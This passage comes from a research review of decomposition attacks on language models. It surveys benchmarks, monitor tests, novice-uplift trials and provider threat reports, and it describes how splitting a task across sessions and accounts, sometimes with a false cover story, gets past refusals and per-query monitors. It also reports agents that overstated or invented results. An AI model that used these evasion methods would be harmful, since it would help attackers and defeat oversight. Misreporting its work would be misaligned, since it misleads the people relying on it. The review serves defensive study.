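| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 points | 13 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16 points | 21 points |

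For the two agents with strong refusal training, the gain on MT-AgentRisk was around a fifth of the gain on DecompBench. One reason is that they refused only about half of the MT-AgentRisk tasks before splitting and completed about a third, so there was less to gain. They also still refused 20% to 24% of the tasks after splitting, compared with about 6% on DecompBench, which suggests that more of the pieces looked harmful. The tasks that real attackers want done might resemble those in either benchmark, or neither.

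### When the agent has every piece

Two studies suggest that decomposition attacks on agents often work even when the agent receives all the pieces in one conversation rather than in separate sessions.

Two actions can be harmless separately but destructive in sequence. For example, Maria might ask her assistant to put the only key to the hall in an old coat, and later to give the old coats to charity. In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) built 483 cases in which an agent's earlier actions make an ordinary-looking final request harmful. Eight agents carried out the final step in 91.2% of cases on average, even though the earlier steps were in the same conversation.

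On 390 of the cases, the attack succeeded 95.1% of the time with the earlier steps and 72.8% of the time with a single request that had the same final goal. Most of the successes therefore did not depend on the sequence. The researchers also wrote the earlier steps into the conversation themselves, instead of having each agent carry them out, and the attacker had full information about the simulated environment. When Li and colleagues used real file and browser tools and gave the attacker only a description of them, the success rate with GPT-4.1 was 35.5%, or 12.5% when the attacker had to improvise without a prepared sequence. *Helpful to a Fault* also found that agents completed more of an illicit task over several turns than after a single prompt, but its attacker adapted each follow-up to the agent's replies, so persuasion may account for some of the increase.

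The second study, *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026), gives agents that write software 199 sets of three work tickets. Each ticket is for a routine change to a program, but the three changes together create a security hole in a team's code. The attacker can add tickets to the team's list and may never communicate with the agent directly.

Nine coding agents produced a working security hole in 53% to 86% of the sets and refused only twice. When researchers asked four of the agents for the flaw outright, the agents produced it 0% to 20.4% of the time. The Claude models mostly refused the direct request, while OpenAI's mostly wrote a safe version of the code.

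By default, each ticket arrived in a fresh session. The researchers then let the agents keep the whole conversation, with these results for the four agents that had also received the direct requests:

| Agent | Fresh session per ticket | Drop with full conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 85.9% | 22.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.8% | 2.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.8% | 15.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.3% | 10.4 points |

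Steinberg and Gal write that full memory closes about half of the gap between split and direct requests. By their own figures for these four agents, it closes less, between about 4% and 35%. An agent working on the third ticket has little reason to look for a pattern in the first two, so a separate monitor with the same information might do better.

These rates apply to sets that passed screening, which discarded about half of the candidates, not to tickets in general. It is also hard to tell deception from carelessness here. Human programmers leave security holes by accident, and an agent that does the same may have failed to notice a bug.

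Since the flaw stays in the code, a reviewer can look for it without knowing who asked for what. Ten AI reviewers that saw the combined changes approved 24.8% of the confirmed flaws on average. When the researchers told five reviewers to approach the code as an attacker would, those reviewers approved between 3.0% and 17.6%. Reviewers with ordinary instructions had helped to screen the sets, which probably makes the attacker instructions look somewhat better by comparison.

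### A weak supervisor with strong helpers

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses a supervising model that plans the attack as it goes, whereas the attacker in DecompBench has a plan from the start. Several of the researchers had worked on the BSD questions, and this experiment extends the idea behind them from questions to agents. It also follows Anthropic's report of a real espionage campaign in which attackers divided up the work.

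The supervisor receives the whole task, hands parts of it to stronger helper agents that don't know the purpose, and combines their results. The tasks were ten hard exercises from Cybench, a set of security puzzles in which the solver proves success by finding a hidden piece of text. The helpers were copies of GPT-5.2. The table shows the percentage of exercises solved with up to ten helpers.

| Supervisor | Alone | With helpers, purpose hidden | With helpers, purpose not hidden |
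|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| GLM-5 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |

With gpt-oss-120b in charge, success depended on the helpers, and hiding the purpose barely reduced it. But GLM-5, a stronger open model, solved nine of the ten exercises by itself, so the helpers could add at most one, and they added none when the purpose was hidden. The gain from helpers therefore depends on the attacker having a weak model, as the uplift in the BSD tests did.

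A related test on 12 exercises, several of them the same, kept the split task in a single conversation with GPT-5.2. Here too gpt-oss-120b solved nothing alone:

| Method | Exercises solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 44.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b passes the whole task to GPT-5.2 | 41.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b splits the task in advance | 27.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b chooses each step after the last answer | 63.9% |

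A fixed plan did worse than no plan, while a plan that changed with the answers did better than the strong model working alone. Splitting can evidently improve the work as well as conceal it, but only if the supervisor can use intermediate results. The 41.7% also shows that GPT-5.2 often did not refuse these exercises when it had the whole task. The experiment treats them as forbidden for testing, so it is better evidence about getting past a monitor than about getting past refusals.

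### How often an ordinary monitor noticed

The monitor in these tests was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, which scored one agent's work at a time. At modest false-positive rates, it caught nearly all attacks that split the task within a single conversation, but it caught the distributed attack only about a fifth as often. The distributed attack could take more than twice as many actions before the monitor caught it. The monitor typically caught single-conversation attacks while they were still gaining access, whereas the distributed attack could be almost finished when it was caught.

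A later test by Brown and colleagues gives a more favourable figure because it counts an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its requests. When they mixed the attacks with legitimate traffic, the ordinary monitor caught 75% of attacks and wrongly blocked 2.72% of legitimate conversations. With ten times as much legitimate traffic, it caught 55% and wrongly blocked 1.47%.

Splitting a task gives the monitor more chances to flag part of it. If the monitor had an independent 10% chance of flagging each of ten agents' transcripts, it would flag at least one in 65% of attacks. But a flag on one transcript does not reveal the other nine, so the provider might stop one subtask while the rest of the attack continues. For this reason, the same study proposes a monitor that compares requests from different accounts.

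Both counts come from one small model that was following a written prompt. A classifier trained for the job would probably catch more. But these false-positive rates would cause problems in a real product, and a monitor limited to roughly the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's classifiers would have missed more of the attacks.

### From exercises to real targets

A security exercise has a known solution, and the supervisor had a tool that told it whether it had found the hidden text. A real target offers no such confirmation, may contain nothing worth finding, and may have people defending it. Ten exercises are also too few for a precise estimate, since each one changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

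Coordination also causes failures. The gpt-oss-120b supervisor's success rate fell from 36.7% to 20.0% when it could use 20 helpers instead of ten. In DecompBench, refusals accounted for at most a third of any agent's failures on split tasks, and mistakes in carrying out the work accounted for the rest. In 57% of its failures, GPT-5-mini first went wrong in the last third of the sequence of steps.

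In one of those failures, the agent misread a reply and passed a wrong value to the next subtask. Every later step used that value, and the agent reported success each time. Because the conversation was cleared between subtasks, the agent couldn't check the value against the original reply. An attacker who understood the task might have noticed the mistake, but one who relied on the agent's reports would have believed the job was done.

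## Whether attackers can split a task they do not understand

A decomposition attack requires someone to split the task into pieces. In the experiments so far, either a model or the researchers did this, starting from a clear statement of the task. A real attacker may want a model's help because they don't understand the task. If only people who understand a task can split it, decomposition attacks will mostly help attackers who already need less help.

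In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues raised the objection to their own argument that an attacker has to know both how the pieces fit together and which permitted requests will produce them.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Understanding a task involves at least four kinds of knowledge, and people often have some without the others. Maria needs a plan for the party that includes the cake, the hall, the band, the cinema tickets and the order to do everything in. She also needs to know which pieces matter most. The guests would forgive a missing band, but the surprise fails if Tom arrives at six, so if she is short of time she should sort out the cinema first.

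She has to judge whether the answers she gets are right. If the baker tells her that a small cake will feed thirty people, she may notice the mistake only if she has served cake to a crowd before. She also has to carry out the plan, which includes icing the message and keeping thirty people quiet in a dark hall. Practical work like this often takes tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and can't fully write down. For example, a baker can feel when dough has been kneaded enough but would struggle to explain it in writing.

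Someone can know how to plan a task without being able to carry it out. Maria, for example, knows what a party consists of but can't bake. An attacker like her needs a great deal of help but can ask for it in pieces. gpt-oss-120b was in a similar position when it solved security exercises only with stronger helpers. The objection that attackers can't split a task they don't understand is therefore strongest against those who can neither plan the task nor do it.

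### Where a plan can come from

Glukhov and colleagues suggested that the attacker might learn the task's structure from the target model. For example, the model would refuse to plan Tom's surprise party but would plan an ordinary birthday party, and the two plans differ by little more than the cinema tickets. This works only if the forbidden task resembles a permitted one, and even then the attacker may not be able to work out the part that differs.

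Attackers can get a split more directly from an open model without refusal training, because it will plan the forbidden task itself. The model doesn't have to be able to do the task. Brown and colleagues showed this with Qwen2.5-7B, whose subquestions drew useful answers from GPT-5 on biology questions that Qwen usually got wrong by itself. After they trained Qwen on 700 splits of harmless exam questions, it split the forbidden ones better, although part of the reported gain came from asking more subquestions.

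A person who knows nothing about a task can therefore at least start from an open model's plan. Whether that is enough depends on how good the plan is and what the person can do with the answers.

### A small model in place of a beginner

Brown and colleagues call unguarded models "cheap (but imperfect)" substitutes for non-expert humans. But the small model had advantages that many beginners lack, so their results may not show that people can split tasks they do not understand.

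Qwen scored near chance because the researchers had selected questions that it got wrong, and it might still have answered many other biology questions correctly. Training on huge amounts of text gives even a small model the vocabulary of most subjects, so it can word a question much as a student of the subject would. A person who scored 25% because they had never studied biology would have far less knowledge and vocabulary to draw on.

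The multiple-choice format also helped, because Brown and colleagues gave the model the four answer options both when it wrote its subquestions and when it combined the replies. A beginner would first have to think of the possibilities. The test is therefore better evidence that a weak model can investigate possibilities it is given than that it can come up with them.

People also have some advantages over the small model. They can keep asking questions for weeks, watch a video of somebody doing the job, or take a puzzling answer to a friend who knows more, so the model's score is not an upper limit on what a beginner could achieve.

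### Plans for 491 programming tasks

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, tested planning without answer options. They created synthetic programming tasks, each with an unauthorised purpose, and ran the resulting programs only in an isolated environment. They used nine tasks to develop the procedure, and two commercial models refused all of the remaining 491 when asked directly.

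The attacker was a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with its refusal behaviour removed. It wrote one plan for each task, with a separate request for every piece. The researchers sent each request once to a guarded model, tested the pieces, and then tested the assembled program.

| Stage | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Plans in a valid format | 491 | 491 |
| Answers in a form the test software could read | 2,038 | 2,149 |
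| Pieces that passed their own tests | 1,845 | 2,149 |
| Tasks that worked from end to end | 262 | 491 |

The perfect score for plans is weaker evidence than it seems, because a plan counted as valid if it had the right format, whether or not it led to a working program. Each task came with a list of two to six outputs that the program had to produce, and the plan contained one request for each, so the researchers had already done part of the splitting. Maria would have a similar head start if somebody gave her the list "cake, hall, band, tickets" and she only had to write the orders.

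The 262 complete programs are better evidence. Sun and colleagues excluded any task that the Qwen model could complete directly within a fixed output limit, so in all 262 cases a model successfully split a task that it had failed to do alone. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that an attacker must be able to do a task to split it, at least when the task description lists the parts.

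Most of the other 229 tasks probably came close to succeeding. One faulty piece was enough to make a task fail, so all 304 faulty pieces belonged to these tasks, an average of about 1.3 each. It is unclear from the counts whether Qwen worded those requests badly or the guarded model answered good requests wrongly.

### Why programs are easier to check

An attacker who could tell which pieces were faulty could request them again and complete more tasks. About 86% of the pieces worked the first time. If a second request succeeded as often as the first, and failures were independent, one retry for each faulty piece would raise the share of completed tasks from about half to about nine in ten. This estimate is optimistic because a badly worded request would probably fail again.

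In programming, an attacker can often find mistakes without understanding them. An automatic test takes seconds, costs almost nothing and can be run hundreds of times. When every piece has its own test, a failure also shows which piece to replace. But somebody has to write the tests, and in this experiment they came with the tasks. An attacker without tests could still run the finished program to see whether it worked as intended, but would find it harder to identify the faulty piece.

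Laboratory work offers much less of this. A result uses up materials, can take days, and may be hard for a beginner to interpret. If an experiment fails, the instructions may have been wrong, or the beginner may have followed them badly. A beginner who can't tell which happened doesn't know whether to ask the model a new question or to practise.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much language models help beginners with practical work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet without language models or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps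 for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three tasks at the core of that sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be chance.

The trial does not rule out that the models helped. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models did better on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, though this too could be chance. They also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would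 mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

The details are more informative about the four kinds of knowledge than the main result is. In the DNA-joining task, the models frequently recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first orders sooner than the others, but asked for the correct materials at a similar rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not notice a wrong or incomplete answer, or know what to ask next, whereas experts can do both.

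On the cell-growing task, heavy users of the language models were not significantly more likely to succeed than light users. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that demonstration conveys tacit knowledge better than text does.

But the need for tacit knowledge did not always stop beginners. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells look healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. The researchers expected beginners to find it difficult, yet more than half of those without language models succeeded. Anyone who argues that beginners will fail because a skill is tacit therefore needs evidence about that particular skill.

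### What the trial leaves open about splitting

The researchers in the trial had already divided the work into tasks with stated goals, so participants had an outline of the plan and didn't have to split a forbidden task themselves. The companies' safety classifiers were switched off, so participants had little reason to hide what they were doing. They also didn't have to join the steps into one continuous project, find a laboratory or obtain the materials from outside.

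The trial still offers indirect evidence, because a beginner who had to conceal the goal would probably have got less useful help than these participants did. A model can't adapt its advice to a goal the user hides. If the benefit was modest when people could ask openly, splitting the task would probably not have helped the same people more with the same models. This conclusion is tentative because the estimate has a wide range, and it applies only to people who write their own questions. Newer models may also make fewer mistakes, which would matter most to users who can't spot them.

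### Beginners at a computer

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect for work done entirely on a computer. Beginners worked on eight sets of biology problems and could spend many hours on some sets. Ten participants had no scientific background, and 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. Participants with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87.

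The models came from the same period as those in the laboratory trial, so the tasks probably explain more of the gap between the two results than the models do. A correct reply from a model completes a question-answering task, but in a laboratory someone still has to act on it. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, someone who helped to run the laboratory trial points out that OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Knowledge of that kind was evidently not enough for most beginners to complete the practical work.

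Some of the problems also came with help that an attacker who did not understand the task would lack. Five of the eight sets were multiple choice. In one of the longer tasks, participants received the published paper that described the method, so they did not have to find the plan themselves. On three of the four sets with an expert comparison, beginners with models did better than experts without them, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

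Language models working alone often did better than beginners who used them. This suggests that the beginners asked poor questions, misread good answers or replaced them with worse ones. An attacker who lets a program do all the splitting may therefore do better than one who tries to direct the program, because the attacker's ignorance affects fewer decisions.

An attacker needs the skill to split a task only if the model refuses the direct request, and most participants may not have needed to split anything. Of those with access to models, 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the safeguards. This figure is self-reported, and companies have changed their safeguards since.

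### Which attackers the objection covers

Lack of expertise does little to stop an attacker from splitting a programming task. An open model can write the plan, tests can find the faulty pieces and a computer can run the result, so a beginner may need to contribute little except the goal. But as in the experiments with agents, an open model that can plan and check the whole task may be nearly good enough to do it without the guarded model. Splitting therefore helps a beginner most when a task is much easier to plan and check than to do.

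In laboratory work, the objection is much stronger when the attacker is a complete beginner. A plan is only a small part of what such a person lacks. They also need practice, which the target model cannot supply through text. Weapons programmes have further requirements that no set of answers can meet, as Judge Warren noted in the hydrogen-bomb case.

The argument that attackers cannot split a task they do not understand is weaker for a trained person who lacks one specialism. A chemist who needs some biology, or a programmer who has never worked with a certain kind of system, can often write a sensible plan and recognise many bad answers. They may also have the practical skills for most of the work. Such an attacker can benefit from a stronger model and knows enough to ask for help in harmless pieces. Several people can also pool their knowledge, so that none of them has to understand the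 whole task.

A specialist who already knows every part might only save time, though a project can depend on that time to get finished. Decomposition probably helps people with partial expertise most, so the claim that it helps those who need it least is only partly right. None of these studies measured how much people with partial expertise gain.

### The missing comparison

A direct test would have beginners, experts and small open models split the same tasks. The tasks could be harmless, such as repairing a faulty program or designing a simple electronic circuit. The researchers would instruct the target model to refuse any request for a whole task, and would give every participant the same number of requests. They would also measure how many tasks each group completed without the target model, because otherwise an expert's existing knowledge would look like uplift.

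The researchers could then supply one kind of knowledge at a time. Some beginners would receive an expert's plan, others a ranking of the pieces by importance, and others a reliable test for every answer. If the plan helped most, the original objection would be right for those tasks. If the tests helped most, beginners could already split the tasks well enough, and their main difficulty would be recognising mistakes. Another group of beginners would leave all the splitting to an open model, which would show whether using one removes the need for expertise.

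The number of participants needed would depend heavily on how difficult the tasks are. If each person attempts one task, a study needs about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 25% to 45%. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, which is closer to the completion rates in the laboratory trial, it needs more than 400 in each group.

Experts would be harder to study than beginners. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, another version of the organiser's note, recommends that researchers start piloting trial designs for expert uplift now. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether randomised trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects on biology outside the study. A trial of task splitting would have the same problem, since paid volunteers with a harmless task and a fixed number of requests may give up much sooner than a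 determined attacker.

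## What has been seen in deployed systems

Researchers can't recruit determined attackers for trials, so most of what the public knows about them comes from the companies whose models they used. Some of these companies publish threat reports that describe accounts they have banned and what the users were trying to do. In a few cases, users split a task to get past a model's safeguards.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

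Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. The company discovered the operation in mid-September 2025, named the attackers GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored them. The attackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

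The attackers' software divided each operation into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. According to Anthropic, each job looked legitimate on its own. The software tracked progress and combined the results across sessions, much as in the laboratory attacks with agents.

But the attackers also lied about who they were, telling Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic considers this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. Many of the jobs were innocent only if the story was true. Checking whether somebody else's password works, for example, is a crime unless the owner has given permission.

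It is also unclear how much of the plan Claude had access to. Anthropic writes that Claude carried out parts of the attack without the wider malicious context, but also that Claude divided the attacks into those parts. Any instance that did the dividing must have had access to much of the plan, so the cover story probably mattered more there than the splitting did. The campaign shows that real attackers split tasks, but not how well splitting would have worked without the cover story.

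Anthropic attributes the discovery to the "sustained nature" of the attack. At its peak, the attackers' software sent thousands of requests, several per second. A later Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), counted 30 known attack techniques in the campaign. Dozens of medium-risk attackers each used about as many, so counting techniques would not have singled out this campaign.

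After the first alarm, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Brown and colleagues write that the company identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. The investigation probably did involve that, but Anthropic's own description leaves open whether an automatic monitor linked the sessions or one unusually busy account raised the alarm, a difference that matters to anyone designing a stateful monitor.

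Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers, who had to check everything it reported. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or by presenting public information as a critical discovery. Anthropic regards these mistakes as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

Outsiders can check very little of this account. Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other defenders can search for in their own records. It says it notified the affected organisations and the authorities directly. After a later Anthropic report, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the company was making further claims "that cannot be verified" and that the media repeated them uncritically. One post is not evidence that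 Anthropic is wrong, and the complaint fits the 2025 report better than the later one, which lists indicators for several operations.

### Cases of deliberate splitting

Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), contains a clearer case of decomposition. An Iranian attacker, GTG-30006, was building spyware and fake login pages to use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The attacker also divided projects into individually harmless web-development requests. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards performed less consistently when the work was spread over later, smaller sessions.

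This is the closest these reports come to comparing direct requests with split ones. However, Anthropic gives a refusal rate only for the direct requests, and "nine out of ten" could describe ten requests or thousands. The attacker also used free accounts belonging to 16 one-person organisations, so the safeguards may have failed partly because the attacker's history was spread across those accounts.

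OpenAI found a similar pattern in 2025, when it banned several ChatGPT accounts used to help develop malicious software. OpenAI (2025) linked the accounts to one Russian-language operator. According to The Hacker News (2025), the models refused direct requests for malicious content, so the operator asked for building blocks of code, none of which was malicious on its own, and assembled them.

A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic says its safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the group's full intent. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working device.

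The group already had hardware and expertise, and used Claude in place of software engineers. It is a real example of an attacker with partial expertise, the kind that seems likely to gain most from splitting. Anthropic describes the same pattern in three other weapons cases, two in China and one in Russia.

Attackers also divide work between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different points in an operation. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform for virologists automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Unlike the attackers in Jones and colleagues' experiments, the platform did not need to split requests, because it could send each one whole to whichever model would answer. The result for the providers was still similar, because Anthropic's records would no longer contain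 the most revealing requests.

### Misuse that only resembles splitting

Many long-running operations with numerous accounts are ordinary repeated misuse, in which each output is already objectionable and the attacker wants more of them. One Kenyan operator had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous public comment. A per-query safeguard could detect this request from its wording, without any record of earlier batches. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that generated social media content and requested code to automate logins across several platforms.

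Other attackers divide tasks to work faster. A group of Chinese-speaking operators had a lead agent split reconnaissance among many subagents working in parallel, as a legitimate team might do with a large software project. Anthropic does not suggest that they did this to evade the safeguards.

Some cases are hard to classify. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) concerns a Russian-speaking developer of Windows malware. According to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors*, the operation used each temporary email account for one session, in which it made one small improvement. This kept each account's history short, but a request to improve malware may still look malicious by itself.

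In another case, a Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic found this difficult to detect because each quote request, tender document and supplier search seemed ordinary. But the buyer also had Claude write briefings that described the plan as a way around European trade controls. A monitor with access to the account's whole history would have seen this stated purpose, though a careful attacker would not have written it down.

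### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

The best evidence that attackers can coordinate many accounts comes from illicit distillation, which is secretly training a model on the answers of a competitor's model. Unlike a decomposition attacker, the copier wants the model's general skills, and most of the answers are harmless. But both have to spread requests over many accounts without the provider connecting them.

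In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 700 per account. The companies bought access from resellers that run large networks of false accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with requests from unrelated customers.

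In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns, most of them larger. The table gives the minimum number of exchanges it attributed to each company.

| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
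| Zhipu | none | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

Using many accounts is evidently practical. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The split tasks in DecompBench averaged six pieces, so an attacker with access to such a pool would have far more accounts than pieces.

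Providers can also detect coordinated accounts, at least at this scale. Anthropic linked accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and information from other companies. It also used the content of the prompts. One prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow skill form a pattern. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

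Much of this success would not carry over to a decomposition attack, because six different requests contain no repetition and add almost nothing to the provider's traffic. Shared payment methods and internet addresses could still connect the requests, but may identify the reseller rather than the attacker. In another of Anthropic's biology cases, one account turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. When attackers steal access, the provider records their requests as the legitimate owner's. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who ran a hacking campaign this way for a month.

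Detection also didn't stop the copying. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's totals were higher in the second report than in the first, although better detection may account for some of the increase.

Anthropic made these attributions itself, and several leading Chinese companies deny that they have relied on distillation. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February report to argue for export controls on advanced chips. OpenAI, which also competes with them, has given Anthropic's account some support. According to Just Security, it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

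### Why threat reports cannot show how common splitting is

A provider can report only the attacks it detects, and decomposition attacks are meant to avoid detection. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts in single conversations and another 100 by splitting tasks across accounts. If the provider catches 60 of the first kind and 6 of the second, split tasks will make up 9% of its known cases, although they were half of the attempts. The provider will also tend to catch careless attackers, such as those who send several requests per second or write down their purpose.

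Task splitting may, however, be more common in published reports than among the attacks that providers detect, because an attacker who splits a task makes a more interesting case study than one who asks for a phishing email. Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found.

Larger samples have the same problem. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, but they chose accounts that had enough detail to classify. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a total of more than 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024, but does not give the number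 of accounts OpenAI examined or estimate how many it missed.

The closest thing to a base rate comes from Anthropic's biology investigators. They reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that they considered adversarial, and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Their review covers some legitimate work as well as the suspicious work, but they did not report how many of the suspicious projects involved splitting.

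Outside evidence sometimes confirms that an operation existed. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of Korean-language accounts whose technical traces overlapped with those in a report by Trellix, a security company, on attacks against diplomatic missions in South Korea. But Trellix could not have confirmed how the attackers worded their requests or which ones ChatGPT refused, because only OpenAI's logs contain that information and outsiders cannot inspect them.

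Providers have reasons to slant these accounts. Reporting a disrupted attack makes a company look vigilant and its model powerful, while reporting a successful one may make it look negligent. Admissions such as Anthropic's remark about fragmented requests are more credible because they don't make the company look good.

### What a useful incident report would contain

Suppose the town's businesses had a shared security office that investigated Maria's party. A useful report would start with the hotel's refusal when she openly asked it to organise a surprise party. She then placed five orders over three days, two of them under another name. Four suppliers accepted, and the baker refused to write the message. On the third day a cinema clerk became suspicious because Maria insisted that Tom's film must not end before seven. By then the hall and the band had already taken her money. The report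 would also record that she could have done the icing herself.

For an attack on a language model, the equivalent details are the number of requests, sessions and accounts, the refusal rates for the whole task and for the pieces, the signal that led to detection, and how much the attacker had finished by then. The provider should also estimate how much more the model helped the attacker than other available models would have. To put the case in context, the provider should state how many accounts it searched, how many suspected cases it reviewed, and how it chose which ones to publish.

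If the attackers used a cover story, the provider could test its effect by replaying the logged requests in a simulated environment, giving the model the whole task and the separate pieces, each with and without the story. If Claude accepted GTG-1002's pieces only with the story, the story was necessary. If it accepted the whole task with the story, splitting the task added little.

Some of these details could identify victims or help other attackers, so a provider could not publish all of them. It could let an independent investigator, bound by a confidentiality agreement, check the published figures against the logs. It could then publish the investigator's findings, even where they contradicted its own.

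## Tests of monitors that read many queries together

Threat reports show that providers sometimes connect the pieces of a split task, but not how often they fail to. Researchers can measure both successes and failures in a test because they plant the attacks themselves. The easiest setting for a stateful monitor is a single conversation, where every piece arrives in order from one person. The hardest is a stream of requests from many people whom the provider cannot tell apart.

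### Judging a conversation as it grows

The simplest stateful monitor rereads the conversation after each user message and judges whether the requests together serve a forbidden purpose, even if the latest one would look harmless alone. Suppose Maria sends all her requests to one party planner. After her first message, the conversation contains only an order for a cake. After her fourth, it also contains requests for a hall, a band and two cinema tickets for a colleague who must stay out until seven.

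*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a 2025 paper by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, proposed a monitor of this type. After each request, a language model receives all the user's requests so far, without the target model's answers, and gives a new verdict. The paper also introduced DecomposedHarm, a collection of tasks split into separate requests. Its section on agents contains 582 harmful tasks, each made up of three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless tasks.

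*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports that the 2025 paper also found that monitors recognised the attacks less well when unrelated harmless requests came between the harmful ones. This matters even when nobody is trying to confuse the monitor, because people often change the subject mid-conversation.

### The answer that completes the task

A monitor that reads only requests can't detect how much the answers help. If Maria asks the planner how to keep somebody busy until seven, the planner might say it depends on the person or give her a timed plan for the whole evening. Her request is the same in both cases, but only the second answer gets her much closer to a surprise party.

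Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, therefore built TurnGate, a monitor that checks each answer before the user receives it. Its job is to block the first answer that would complete the information needed for a harmful goal. Let $x_t$ be the conversation up to and including the answer at turn $t$, and let $g$ be the goal. If $\mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g)$ equals 1 when a capable person could achieve $g$ with the information in $x_t$, then the turn to block is

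$$t^* = \min\{t : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\}.$$

A block before $t^*$ may refuse somebody who is only curious, and a block after it comes too late.

To get training data, Shen and colleagues had an automated attacker pursue 200 harmful goals in chemistry and 200 in cybersecurity. It tried a different line of questions whenever an answer didn't help, and an evaluator checked after every answer whether the attacker had enough information to achieve its goal. The same program held conversations about 400 harmless goals that involved similar technical vocabulary. Twenty conversations per goal produced 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless dialogues.

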